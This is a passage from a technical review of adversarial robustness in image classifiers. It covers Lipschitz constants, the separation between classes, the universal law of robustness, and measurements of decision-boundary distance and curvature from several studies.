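If the top class leads by 2 and the Lipschitz constant is 32, no perturbation smaller than 0.031, about 8/255, can change the label. Raising the constant to 400 shrinks this guaranteed radius to 0.0025, less than one brightness level. A network with a large constant may still be robust, because the direction in which its outputs change fastest need not point towards another class.

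The Lipschitz constant L means little without the lead M. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both M and L by ten and changes no prediction. *LiST* (2026) uses this fact in training, because dividing the scores by a temperature is equivalent to dividing the Lipschitz constant by it. A network that gives every image the same scores has a constant of zero but cannot tell images apart.

A network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if every layer does, so a small constant can be built into the architecture. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, showed that this can reduce expressive power. A ReLU network with such layers cannot represent the absolute value function. That function has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so every layer would have to preserve the gradient's norm. A ReLU unit does this only when its input is positive, and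 a network whose units are always active is linear. Anil et al. replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts small groups of activations and so only reorders the gradient, and proved that the resulting networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. Some of the accuracy that Lipschitz-constrained networks lose is therefore due to their activation function, not to robustness.

### The separation argument

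If images of different classes lay so close together that a perturbation within the budget could turn one into the other, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this is the case in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* by measuring the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance between any two images with different labels in four data sets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers), CIFAR-10 and a nine-class subset of ImageNet.

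| Data set | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test image to training image | Budget ε | Training distance divided by budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 | 36 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget, so perturbations within the budget cannot turn two images from different classes into the same image. However, Yang and colleagues had to leave out a handful of images, such as one SVHN photograph that appears twice with different labels.

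They then proved that a suitable classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. Its score for class i is the distance from the image to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and it picks the class with the smallest score:

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

Moving x by a distance s changes its distance to any set by at most s, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. An image of class y scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score and the prediction stays the same. On CIFAR-10, r is half of 0.212, or 0.106. This is about 27 brightness levels, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

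Yang and colleagues conclude that the accuracy cost must come from the training methods and is not inherent in the data. These methods either fail to make the network locally Lipschitz or fail to generalise.

This conflicts with an earlier theoretical example in which robustness unavoidably reduces accuracy. There, one feature equals the label except for occasional flips, and many weak features are Gaussian with mean +r or −r depending on the label. A classifier that averages the weak features is almost always right, but an attacker with a budget of 2r can move all their means to the other class's values. A robust classifier therefore has to rely on the strong feature, and it is wrong whenever that feature is flipped. Yang and colleagues answer that the classes in this example overlap, because Gaussians have unbounded support. They add that the impossibility result requires a budget of at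 least 2r, whereas the budgets used for images are well below the separation between classes.

Their answer is right that such a classifier exists, but separation is easy to achieve in $\ell_\infty$ distance. This distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so a distance of 0.212 requires only that one colour value in one pixel differs by 54 levels. Most pairs of photographs from the same class probably differ by that much too. So the weak features in the example can still be a fair model of the evidence a network learns, even if whole images are far apart.

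The construction also measures distances to every possible image of a class, but a training set contains only a sample of them. The practical counterpart is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by the closest training images. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* that its natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 is only about 35%. Yang and colleagues trained a WideResNet to 100.00% natural and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's test images by including those images in the training data. Their result shows that the architecture can represent a robust and accurate solution, but not whether any method can find one from the training images alone.

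### Measured constants

To compare training methods, Yang and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants with a search much like PGD:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}$$

The search takes ten steps and may miss the true maximum, so the result is a lower bound. The numerator adds up the changes in all class scores, and one class's lead over another can't fall by more than this total. The naturally trained CIFAR-10 network had a measured constant of 426, so an attacker at ε = 0.031 can reduce a lead by up to about 13. The adversarially trained network's constant was 26, which gives a limit of about 0.8. These are averages over images, and the limit for an individual image can be much higher.

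| Training method | CIFAR-10: natural / robust accuracy | CIFAR-10: constant | Restricted ImageNet: natural / robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 93.81% / 0.00% | 425.71 | 93.47% / 7.89% | 32,228.51 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 80.74% / 21.32% | 28.53 | 88.51% / 62.14% | 886.75 |
| Local linearity penalty | 91.44% / 22.05% | 94.68 | 93.44% / 52.62% | 4,795.66 |
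| Natural plus adversarial loss (λ = 0.5) | 85.11% / 39.58% | 20.67 | 92.02% / 79.24% | 451.57 |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% / 43.51% | 26.23 | 90.33% / 82.25% | 287.97 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 84.96% / 43.66% | 28.01 | 92.27% / 79.90% | 2,144.66 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55% / 46.63% | 22.42 | 90.75% / 82.28% | 396.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46% / 48.58% | 13.05 | 88.92% / 82.13% | 200.90 |

Robust accuracy here is accuracy under ten-step PGD, and each figure comes from a single run. β is the weight on the penalty in TRADES. The local linearity row probably understates the method's performance. Yang and colleagues used their own implementation, whereas Qin and colleagues reported more than twice the robust accuracy on a similar network under a stronger attack.

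All the methods that train on adversarial examples produce much smaller Lipschitz constants than natural training, but within that group a smaller constant does not reliably indicate greater robustness. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-norm penalty and TRADES with β = 1 have nearly the same constant, but their robust accuracies are 21% and 44%. Adding the natural loss to the adversarial loss lowers both the constant and robust accuracy compared with adversarial training alone.

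Lowering the constant further eventually stops improving robust accuracy and can reduce it. On Restricted ImageNet, raising β from 3 to 6 halves the constant and lowers natural accuracy by 1.8 points, with no gain in robust accuracy. On MNIST, the same change in a small network cuts the constant from 7.83 to 2.87, natural accuracy from 98.96% to 97.54%, and robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%. Past some point the penalty makes the network too flat to separate the classes well, so the correct class's score lead over the other classes shrinks along with the constant.

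Croce and colleagues repeated the measurement on CIFAR-10 leaderboard networks, layer by layer for those that share the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. For each of 256 images, they searched within a distance of 8/255 for the pair of points with the steepest change between them. The naturally trained network had the largest constant at every layer. Two of the most robust networks had the smallest constants at the output, but in the middle layers only the naturally trained network had larger constants than these two. Both use Swish activations, while the others use ReLU, and this difference may change the scale of the activations.

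Dividing each layer's output by its length before measuring removes the scale, so that only changes in direction count. Measured this way, all the robust networks had constants of the same order of magnitude at every layer, so part of the spread in raw constants is a difference in scale. Across architectures, the raw output constant falls clearly as robust accuracy rises, but the more robust networks also tend to be larger and trained on more data.

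Certified upper bounds avoid the risk that a search misses the steepest point. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computed such bounds for two fully connected networks, both at least 98% accurate, one of which was trained with robustness objectives. At every radius from 1/256 to 1/2, the robustly trained network had a smaller bound and fewer failures under attack.

Other recent experiments constrain the Lipschitz constant directly. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025), two simple CIFAR-10 networks had the same natural accuracy, about 45%, which is far below what ordinary networks reach. The one with the tighter bound lost accuracy more slowly as the attack grew stronger. *LipSSD* (2026), by contrast, found that tightening the constraint on object detectors lowered accuracy on unperturbed images but raised it under attack.

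### Where the accuracy goes

Robust networks lose a lot of accuracy between training and test images. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 99.84% accurate on natural training images and 83.51% on natural test images, a gap of 16 points compared with 6 for natural training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy fell by 50 points, from about 93% on training images to 43.51% on test images. In linear classification, by contrast, a smaller Lipschitz constant means a larger margin and better generalisation.

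If poor generalisation causes the loss of natural accuracy, improving generalisation should recover some of it. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, it raised the natural accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%, while natural training reached 96.66%. On CIFAR-10, TRADES with β = 6 gained almost four points of robust accuracy but only 0.2 points of natural accuracy, leaving it nine points behind natural training. Plain adversarial training gained 1.7 points of natural accuracy there, but its robust accuracy did not improve and its Lipschitz constant rose from 26.23 to 31.59. Dropout therefore recovered a large share of the lost natural accuracy on SVHN but little of it on CIFAR-10.

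Adding synthetic training images raised both the natural and the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 leaderboard method by several points. At the smaller $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the best network in Croce and colleagues' 2021 tables had 82.32% robust accuracy and 95.74% natural accuracy, compared with 94.78% natural accuracy for the naturally trained reference. But that network was larger and had extra training data, so a naturally trained network of the same size, trained on the same data, might still have had higher natural accuracy.

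Bai and colleagues reduced the accuracy lost to robustness, without retraining either network, by mixing the output probabilities of a naturally trained network and a robust one. Suppose the robust network has weight α and gives the correct class a probability at least m higher than any other class for every perturbation within the budget. It then contributes a lead of at least αm to the mixture, which the naturally trained network can reduce by at most 1 − α, so the predicted label stays correct whenever αm > 1 − α. With α = 0.8, any lead m above 0.25 is enough. The mixture improves accuracy because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. The naturally trained network can therefore correct many of the robust network's unconfident mistakes on ordinary images without overturning its confident answers under attack.

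In the full method, another small network adjusts the mixing weights for each image depending on whether it looks attacked. On CIFAR-100 the mixture reached 85.21% natural accuracy and 38.72% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Its natural accuracy was ten points higher than that of any network then on the leaderboard. Much of the usual accuracy loss thus comes from requiring one network to be both accurate and robust, although Bai and colleagues still describe the remaining gap to what the separation between classes permits as "huge".

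### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

The accuracy cost might also come from networks being too small. In 2021 Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of any model that fits noisy data closely, which they called a universal law of robustness. For n training examples with d input coordinates and a model with p parameters, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) states it as

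$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is how far the model's average squared error on the training data falls below the noise level, the part of the labels' variance that the inputs cannot explain. Fitting n numbers usually takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a constant that does not grow with n or d takes about nd.

The theorem rests on several assumptions. The training examples are independent, and the labels contain some noise. The model's output changes at a bounded rate as its parameters change, and the parameters are not enormous. The inputs also satisfy isoperimetry, which *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) defines as the condition that, for some constant c, every bounded function with Lipschitz constant L obeys

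$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb{E}f(x)|\ge t\big)\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big)$$

In high dimensions, this means that a function with a small constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs.

In the proof, a model can get below the noise level only if its outputs correlate with the random noise in the labels. A single function chosen in advance that barely varies over the inputs has a probability of only about exp(−ndκ²/L²) of doing this, ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. One of them can be expected to succeed only if p is at least about ndκ²/L², which rearranges to the bound.

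CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, each with 3,072 coordinates, so nd is about 154 million. With κ fixed, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant is about ten times higher for a model with 1.5 million parameters than for one with 154 million. These numbers show only how the bound scales. The theorem concerns the global constant of a model fitted to noisy numerical labels, and a lower bound on that constant cannot be converted into a robust accuracy.

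The factor d comes from assuming isoperimetry, which real images may not satisfy. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) points out that the condition improves on a generic inequality for bounded functions only when L is below $\sqrt{d/c}$, which is about 55 for CIFAR images if c = 1. For arbitrary bounded data, the 2023 conference version of *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a weaker bound of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. With 1.5 million parameters on CIFAR-10, this square root is 0.18, compared with 10 when the factor d is included, so the weaker bound doesn't support the claim that robustness needs d times more parameters.

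The limit on parameter size matters too, since Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that two-layer ReLU networks obey the law up to a logarithmic factor, whatever the size of their weights. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* extends the law to models with several outputs, such as classifiers, and to some kinds of dependent data.

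### Wider networks and perturbation stability

Extra parameters lower the smallest Lipschitz constant a network could have, but training may not find it. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that wider adversarially trained networks had larger local Lipschitz constants. They tracked perturbation stability, the share of images whose predicted label, correct or not, stays the same under every perturbation within the budget. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable. An untrained network that gives every image the same label is perfectly stable, and stability falls as training proceeds. Wu and colleagues therefore see the real trade-off as one between natural accuracy and stability, with robust accuracy as the result.

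They trained WideResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 using TRADES with a penalty weight λ (β above) of 6. Increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised natural accuracy from 76.26% to 84.90% and lowered stability from 69.33% to 67.25%. Robust accuracy rose from 47.81% to 54.18%, but a network of width 5 did about as well, at 54.45%. In the widest network, 31% of images were correct but unstable and 13% were stable but wrong, so instability alone caused more than twice as many robust errors as misclassification alone.

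Wu and colleagues attribute the fall in stability to the local Lipschitz constant, which they estimated from the largest gradient norm over ten attack steps. Their theory is weaker evidence than this measurement because it gives only an upper bound. They prove that the gradient norm grows no faster than the square root of the width for networks whose weights stay close to their starting values, which doesn't show that wider networks are steeper.

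The practical remedy is to penalise wider networks more heavily. The best λ for TRADES was 9 at width 1, 12 at width 5 and 18 at width 10. At width 10, this setting raised robust accuracy to 56.43% but lowered natural accuracy to 82.21%. In a generalised form of adversarial training, where λ = 1 gives the ordinary version, doubling λ raised the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.12% to 55.78%. Its natural accuracy fell from 85.62% to 85.41%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs.

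## The decision boundary: distance, curvature and direction

An attack succeeds when it moves an image across the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Adversarial training therefore has to move the boundary to make a network robust. Researchers have measured how far the boundary moves, which way it turns and how its shape changes.

### Which way the boundary turns

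A linear classifier with no constant term has a flat boundary through the origin, so training can only change the boundary's direction. Feng and Paudice's data set of two points, (1/2, 1/4) and (1/2, 1/2), illustrates why adversarial training changes this direction. Both points are labelled +1, so the direction with the largest margin runs from the origin to the nearest point on the segment joining them. That point is (1/2, 1/4), so natural training tends towards the direction (0.89, 0.45).

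With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1/4, the attacker can move each point anywhere in a square of side 1/2. The first point's square runs from 1/4 to 3/4 horizontally and from 0 to 1/2 vertically, and its closest point to the origin is (1/4, 0). Adversarial training therefore tends towards the direction (1, 0), and the boundary turns by about 27 degrees. At a budget of 1/8, the closest point is the corner (3/8, 1/8) and the direction is (0.95, 0.32), so the second coordinate keeps some weight. At 1/4 the attacker can cancel the first point's second coordinate, so the direction stays at (1, 0) for larger budgets, up to 1/2, where no linear classifier can separate the data under attack.

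Li and colleagues proved in 2020 that gradient descent on the worst-case loss converges to this kind of robust max-margin direction. Their proof needed steps no larger than about $e^{-\sqrt{d}}$ for d input coordinates, which is around 10⁻²⁴ for a CIFAR image if the unknown constant in the exponent is 1. Feng and Paudice's theorem allows any constant step size. They also showed that the distance between the current direction and the final one shrinks at least as fast as ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and that this rate is exact for the two-point data set.

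The two-point example shows where this slow rate comes from. Under attack, when both weights are positive, the first point has a score of $w_1/4$ and the second has $(w_1+w_2)/4$. Once the scores are large, the loss on each point is about e to the minus score, so with step size η,

$$\frac{dw_1}{dt}\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\,e^{-w_1/4}\big(1+e^{-w_2/4}\big),\qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt}\approx\frac{\eta}{4}\,e^{-(w_1+w_2)/4}$$

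Both points increase the first weight, but only the second point increases the second weight. The solution is $w_1\approx 4\ln t$ and $w_2\approx 4\ln\ln t$. The second weight keeps growing, but it becomes negligible compared with the first. After a million steps it is still about a fifth of the first, so a classifier trained for a realistic time still makes some use of the second feature, which has zero weight in the limiting direction.

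Adversarial training can also be arbitrarily slow on linear data. Feng and Paudice prove that for any budget and any number of steps, there is a data set on which the loss is still above a fixed positive constant after that many steps, and on which it rises at infinitely many steps. In natural training with large step sizes, by contrast, the logistic loss eventually falls steadily.

### Distance, curvature and thickness

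A deep network's decision boundary is curved, and its distance from an image depends on the direction in which it is measured. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* shows two-dimensional slices of a single network's input space in which the boundary looks sharply curved, nearly straight or very far away, depending on which two directions span the slice. The distance within a chosen set of directions is the length of the shortest perturbation in that set that changes the predicted label. The margin is this distance when all directions are allowed.

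Principal curvatures describe how the boundary bends at one of its points. Let F be the score of class i minus the score of class j, so that the boundary between them is where F = 0. For a unit vector v that lies along the boundary, the curvature is, up to sign,

$$\kappa(v)=\frac{v^\top H_F\,v}{\|\nabla F\|}$$

where $H_F$ is the Hessian of F with respect to the input. In a space of n coordinates the boundary has n − 1 dimensions and n − 1 principal curvatures, the values of κ along a set of perpendicular directions that includes the most and least curved ones. On a sphere of radius r they all equal 1/r.

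Unlike the input curvature of the loss, κ doesn't change when every score is multiplied by ten, because the Hessian and the gradient of F both grow tenfold. Principal curvatures therefore avoid the problem that the loss can look flat just because the network is confident.

Boundary thickness comes from Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. Take an image $x_r$ that the network assigns to class i, and an adversarial example $x_s$ that it assigns to class j. Let $g_{ij}$ be the probability of class i minus the probability of class j. Thickness is the average length of the part of the segment between them on which $g_{ij}$ lies between two levels α and β:

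$$\Theta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\|x_r-x_s\|\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha<g_{ij}(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\Big]$$

with $x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$. If $x_s$ is the closest boundary point, α = 0 and β = 1, the smallest such length over the data set is the smallest margin. In most experiments, however, Yang, Khanna and colleagues used α = 0 and β = 0.75, which measures how quickly the network becomes confident on the correct side of the boundary.

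For a two-class linear classifier with weights w, that thickness is 1.95/‖w‖, provided the segment is long enough. Multiplying the weights and the constant term by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner but leaves its position, the margins and the zero curvature unchanged. Thickness therefore depends on the network's confidence as well as the boundary's position, and it can change while robust accuracy stays the same.

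Yang, Khanna and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 for 400 epochs, varying one setting at a time: the learning rate, two kinds of weight penalty, early stopping, and cutout, which masks a patch of each image. All five forms of regularisation increased boundary thickness. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller robust generalisation gap. The average margin, estimated along the attack direction, did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones, and the smallest margin was almost zero in every network.

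This correlation does not show that thickness causes robustness. The same settings limit how confidently a network can fit its training images, and lower confidence alone would make the boundary thicker. A more direct test is to thicken the boundary without training on adversarial examples. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, does this, and Yang, Khanna and colleagues thickened the boundary further by adding blends with pure noise. The noise raised accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255 from 2.0% to 11.7%, and accuracy against perturbations made on another network from 46.3% to 78.0%, while natural accuracy fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. A thicker boundary helped, but these networks remained far less robust than adversarially trained ones.

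### Fifty directions around each image

Most studies of the boundary examine one or two directions from each image. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) examines up to fifty. The study used a ResNet-50 and a WideResNet-70-16, each trained on CIFAR-10 once naturally and once adversarially with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. It used 100 test images that the networks classified correctly, ten from each class.

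For each image, Paiton and colleagues used an optimiser to search for the shortest perturbation that changed the label while keeping every pixel within the valid range. They repeated the search until they had fifty perturbations, each orthogonal to all the previous ones. Because the search is approximate, each length is an upper bound on the true distance. They also drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by these perturbations and located the boundary along each one.

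They report accuracy at each perturbation length, scaled by the network's natural accuracy. The table converts those figures into the number of images out of 100 that have a boundary within a given $\ell_2$ distance.

| Distance | Natural training, 1st direction | Natural training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
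| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

The median image is a little over 0.1 from the boundary in the naturally trained network and between 0.5 and 1 from it in the adversarially trained network. Adversarial training moves the boundary away in many directions at once. In the naturally trained network, almost nine in ten images can still be pushed across a boundary within 0.25 along the tenth direction, at right angles to the nine easiest ones.

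The number of directions also suggests that neither boundary is flat. In a linear classifier with ten classes, nine planes separate the correct class from the others. If pixel values had no limits, a search that always takes the shortest perturbation would stay within the space spanned by the nine directions perpendicular to those planes. It would find at most nine perturbations, because every direction at right angles to that space runs parallel to all the planes. Paiton and colleagues found fifty directions for every image in both networks.

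The boundary stays fairly close between those directions too. As they added directions, the average distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of directions, and it varied less in the adversarially trained network. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie behind sharp spikes in the boundary. The random directions support that conclusion less strongly than the fifty found ones, because the measurements include only boundary points inside the valid pixel range. In some of the larger spaces, as many as 60% of directions in the naturally trained network and 40% in the adversarially trained one had no boundary point in that range. The boundary is probably furthest away in those directions.

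To measure curvature, they retrained the ResNet-50s with ELU, a smooth activation function, and used 50 images with ten directions each. Adversarially trained boundaries were flatter, both next to adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. The difference was larger in the spaces the search had found than in random ones. Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, but in the naturally trained network the average tended to be negative, meaning that the boundary tended to bend away from the image. A similar check on the WideResNet, with ten images and eight directions, gave the same result.

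Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature were wrong, including one in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis. They tested each formula on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature is 1/r. The thesis formula omits a normalisation that its projection needs, and its errors range from about 31,000 to 150,000 on spheres of radius 10. Their criticism of Poole and colleagues' 2016 formula looks overstated. Its reported error on every sphere in n dimensions is 1/(rn), exactly the error expected if n − 1 values were right and the remaining one were zero. The zero is for the direction perpendicular to the surface, in which the boundary has no curvature to measure. The curvature results for the loss in the second section do not use any of these formulas.

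Paiton and colleagues also measured the entropy of the wrong classes that appeared among the fifty perturbations. Entropy is higher when more classes appear in more equal numbers. With the ResNet-50, adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, and the average over classes rose from 1.52 to 1.70. With the WideResNet, it rose for six classes, and the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. They interpret this to mean that the classes nearest to an image have less to do with what it resembles. However, the perturbations themselves suggest the opposite, since some of the ships that the adversarially trained network misclassified as cars had gained marks that look like wheels. The average change for the WideResNet is also small compared with the differences between classes, so the entropy result is weak evidence for a general rule.

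Training method affected distance and curvature much more than architecture did. Repeating the experiment on MNIST with five random seeds gave broadly similar results, although the search found fewer than thirty directions for more than 95% of the images.

### Margins over the course of training

Paiton and colleagues measured finished networks, whereas Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) tracked margins during training in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They trained small fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and estimated margins with DeepFool. This attack replaces the network with its linear approximation, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total step approximates the margin. At each epoch, the researchers averaged this estimate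 over 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

In natural training, the average margin rose sharply in the first epoch, then began a decline that continued after accuracy had almost stopped improving. Margins on training and test images were about the same. In adversarial training, where PGD altered half the images in each batch, the margin stayed higher and fell later and by less. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the $\ell_2$ margin ended at nearly twice that of the naturally trained network, even though training had used $\ell_\infty$ perturbations.

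The falling margin doesn't contradict the theorem that natural training of a linear classifier maximises the margin, because the theorem concerns the point nearest the boundary and Mickisch and colleagues averaged over many images. In the two-point example, the first step of natural training from zero gives the direction (0.8, 0.6), with the points at distances 0.55 and 0.70 from the boundary. At the limiting direction the distances are 0.56 and 0.67, so the smallest margin has grown while the average has fallen from 0.625 to 0.615. The same thing might happen in deep networks, though the fall that Mickisch and colleagues measured is much larger.

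They considered and rejected two explanations for the fall in margin. Overfitting is unlikely because test error was falling at the same time. They also argued that the networks do not lack capacity, since the same architectures kept larger margins under adversarial training. That argument holds on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network was nearly as accurate as possible. On harder data, a network could have enough capacity for either wide margins or high accuracy but not for both.

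Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their margins shrank during both natural and adversarial training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that minimising the loss moves the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes an image, that image becomes correctly classified but still has a very small margin. This would lower the average margin of correctly classified images, but they note that it does not explain the whole decline.

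### Discriminative directions

In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) propose that a network places its boundary close to images only along directions that help it tell the training classes apart, and is nearly invariant in all others. They first built a data set with 100 coordinates in which one direction determined the label and the rest were noise. In a network with ten hidden layers, the median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the useful direction. It was 12.4 over the whole space perpendicular to that direction, and 102 in a three-dimensional part of that space. In a random three-dimensional space that included a little of the useful direction, it was 27.9, so measurements in badly chosen directions can hide the difference.

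For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues split images into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high ones carry fine detail. In naturally trained networks on MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 they were more even. To check whether these patterns came from the data or from the convolutional architecture, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every training image and trained again. On MNIST and ImageNet, the pattern of margins largely swapped too. A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had larger margins at those frequencies and still reached 89.67% test accuracy. Fine-tuning an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the filtered images for a few epochs had the same effect on the margins.

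Adversarial training is a less drastic way of changing the data. In the linear example, an attacker with a budget of 1/4 makes the first point's second coordinate useless, so the classifier stops relying on it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in deep networks, where small changes to the training images in some directions can make a network invariant in others. Consistent with this, adversarial training increased the margin of their ImageNet ResNet-50 most at high frequencies, although the naturally trained network's margin there was already much larger than the perturbations used in training. The objective did not directly require a larger margin there, so any explanation has to account for why the boundary moved further than the attack reaches.

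The swapping and filtering experiments are stronger evidence than a comparison of margins alone because they change the data and show that the boundary changes with it. Without such experiments the account risks being circular, since a direction would count as useful just because the boundary lies close along it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure margins in groups of frequencies, which are a convenient basis but probably not the exact features a network uses, so the measurements can miss a lot of detail. On CIFAR-10, for example, the margins are nearly even across frequencies, which shows that useful information exists at all of them but not which directions an attacker will exploit.

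### Excess margin

Adversarial training may push the decision boundary further than the attack requires. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that it increases the margin more than necessary along certain adversarial directions, and they argue that this lowers natural accuracy. Their method, Helper-based Adversarial Training, limits the increase by adding deliberately mislabelled examples during training. They report better natural accuracy without a loss of robustness. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) similarly attributes the accuracy loss to boundaries that extend too far, so that natural examples of one class mix with adversarial examples of another.

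Paiton and colleagues' distances confirm that adversarial training does not produce even margins. After training with a budget of 0.5, the nearest boundary they found was more than 1 away for 40 of the 100 images and less than 0.5 away for 28. However, a wide margin reduces accuracy only if images of another class lie inside it. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images with different labels are 6.8 times the $\ell_\infty$ training budget apart, so a margin of two or three budgets around every training image would contain no training images of another class.

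The harm must therefore come from new images, or from how the boundary bends to stay away from the training images. The better result from Helper-based Adversarial Training shows that the boundary can be better placed, but mislabelled examples also change what the network learns in other ways. A direct test would compare the margins of images that adversarial training newly misclassifies with the margins of similar training images from the wrongly predicted class.

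### The dimpled manifold

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) explains geometrically how the decision boundary forms. Natural images lie on or near a surface, the image manifold, which has perhaps 10 to 100 times fewer dimensions than the input. For CIFAR images that would mean roughly 30 to 300 dimensions out of 3,072. Training positions the boundary to separate the images on this surface, and the network can use all the other dimensions to make the task easier.

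Suppose the images lie on a flat horizontal sheet in three dimensions, with red and blue clusters arranged like a chessboard. In the experiments of Shamir and colleagues, the boundary lay almost along the sheet, with shallow dimples that passed below the red clusters and above the blue ones, rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect between clusters. They describe two phases. In the first, which is fast, the boundary starts well above or below the sheet in most places, and each misclassified image pulls the nearby part of it towards the sheet. The dimples form in the second, slower phase. The network also learns to change its confidence steeply in the direction perpendicular to the sheet, because a shallow dimple is then enough to classify an image with confidence.

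This explains why adversarial perturbations are small and look like noise. The shortest way across the boundary is perpendicular to the sheet, while real images of the other class lie along it. In adversarial training, the altered images lie slightly off the sheet on the wrong side, about 2ε away if the boundary was at a distance ε. The network then has to push its dimples about 2ε deeper to classify them correctly. Shamir and colleagues say this makes training harder and may reduce accuracy, because the boundary has to turn more sharply between neighbouring dimples and can miss small clusters. Once the dimples are deep, the shortest way across runs partly along the sheet, towards real images of another class. This would explain why perturbations of robust networks start to resemble that class.

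The model predicts that an adversarially trained boundary has sharper turns, but Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, both near images and between pairs of test images. The sharpest turns might lie between the points they sampled, but this would need evidence. The model's dimples also wrap partly around their images, which would give positive curvature, whereas the naturally trained boundaries had slightly negative average curvature. Because that average covers all 3,071 directions along the boundary, it could hide positive curvature in the few that run along the manifold.

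Timing is also a difficulty for Shamir and colleagues' account, in which the boundary approaches the images quickly and the dimples then form slowly. Mickisch and colleagues found that the boundary was very close to the images before training, moved away during the first epoch, and then gradually moved closer again. They used small networks on Fashion-MNIST, and larger ones may behave differently, but steadily deepening dimples would have increased the average margin.

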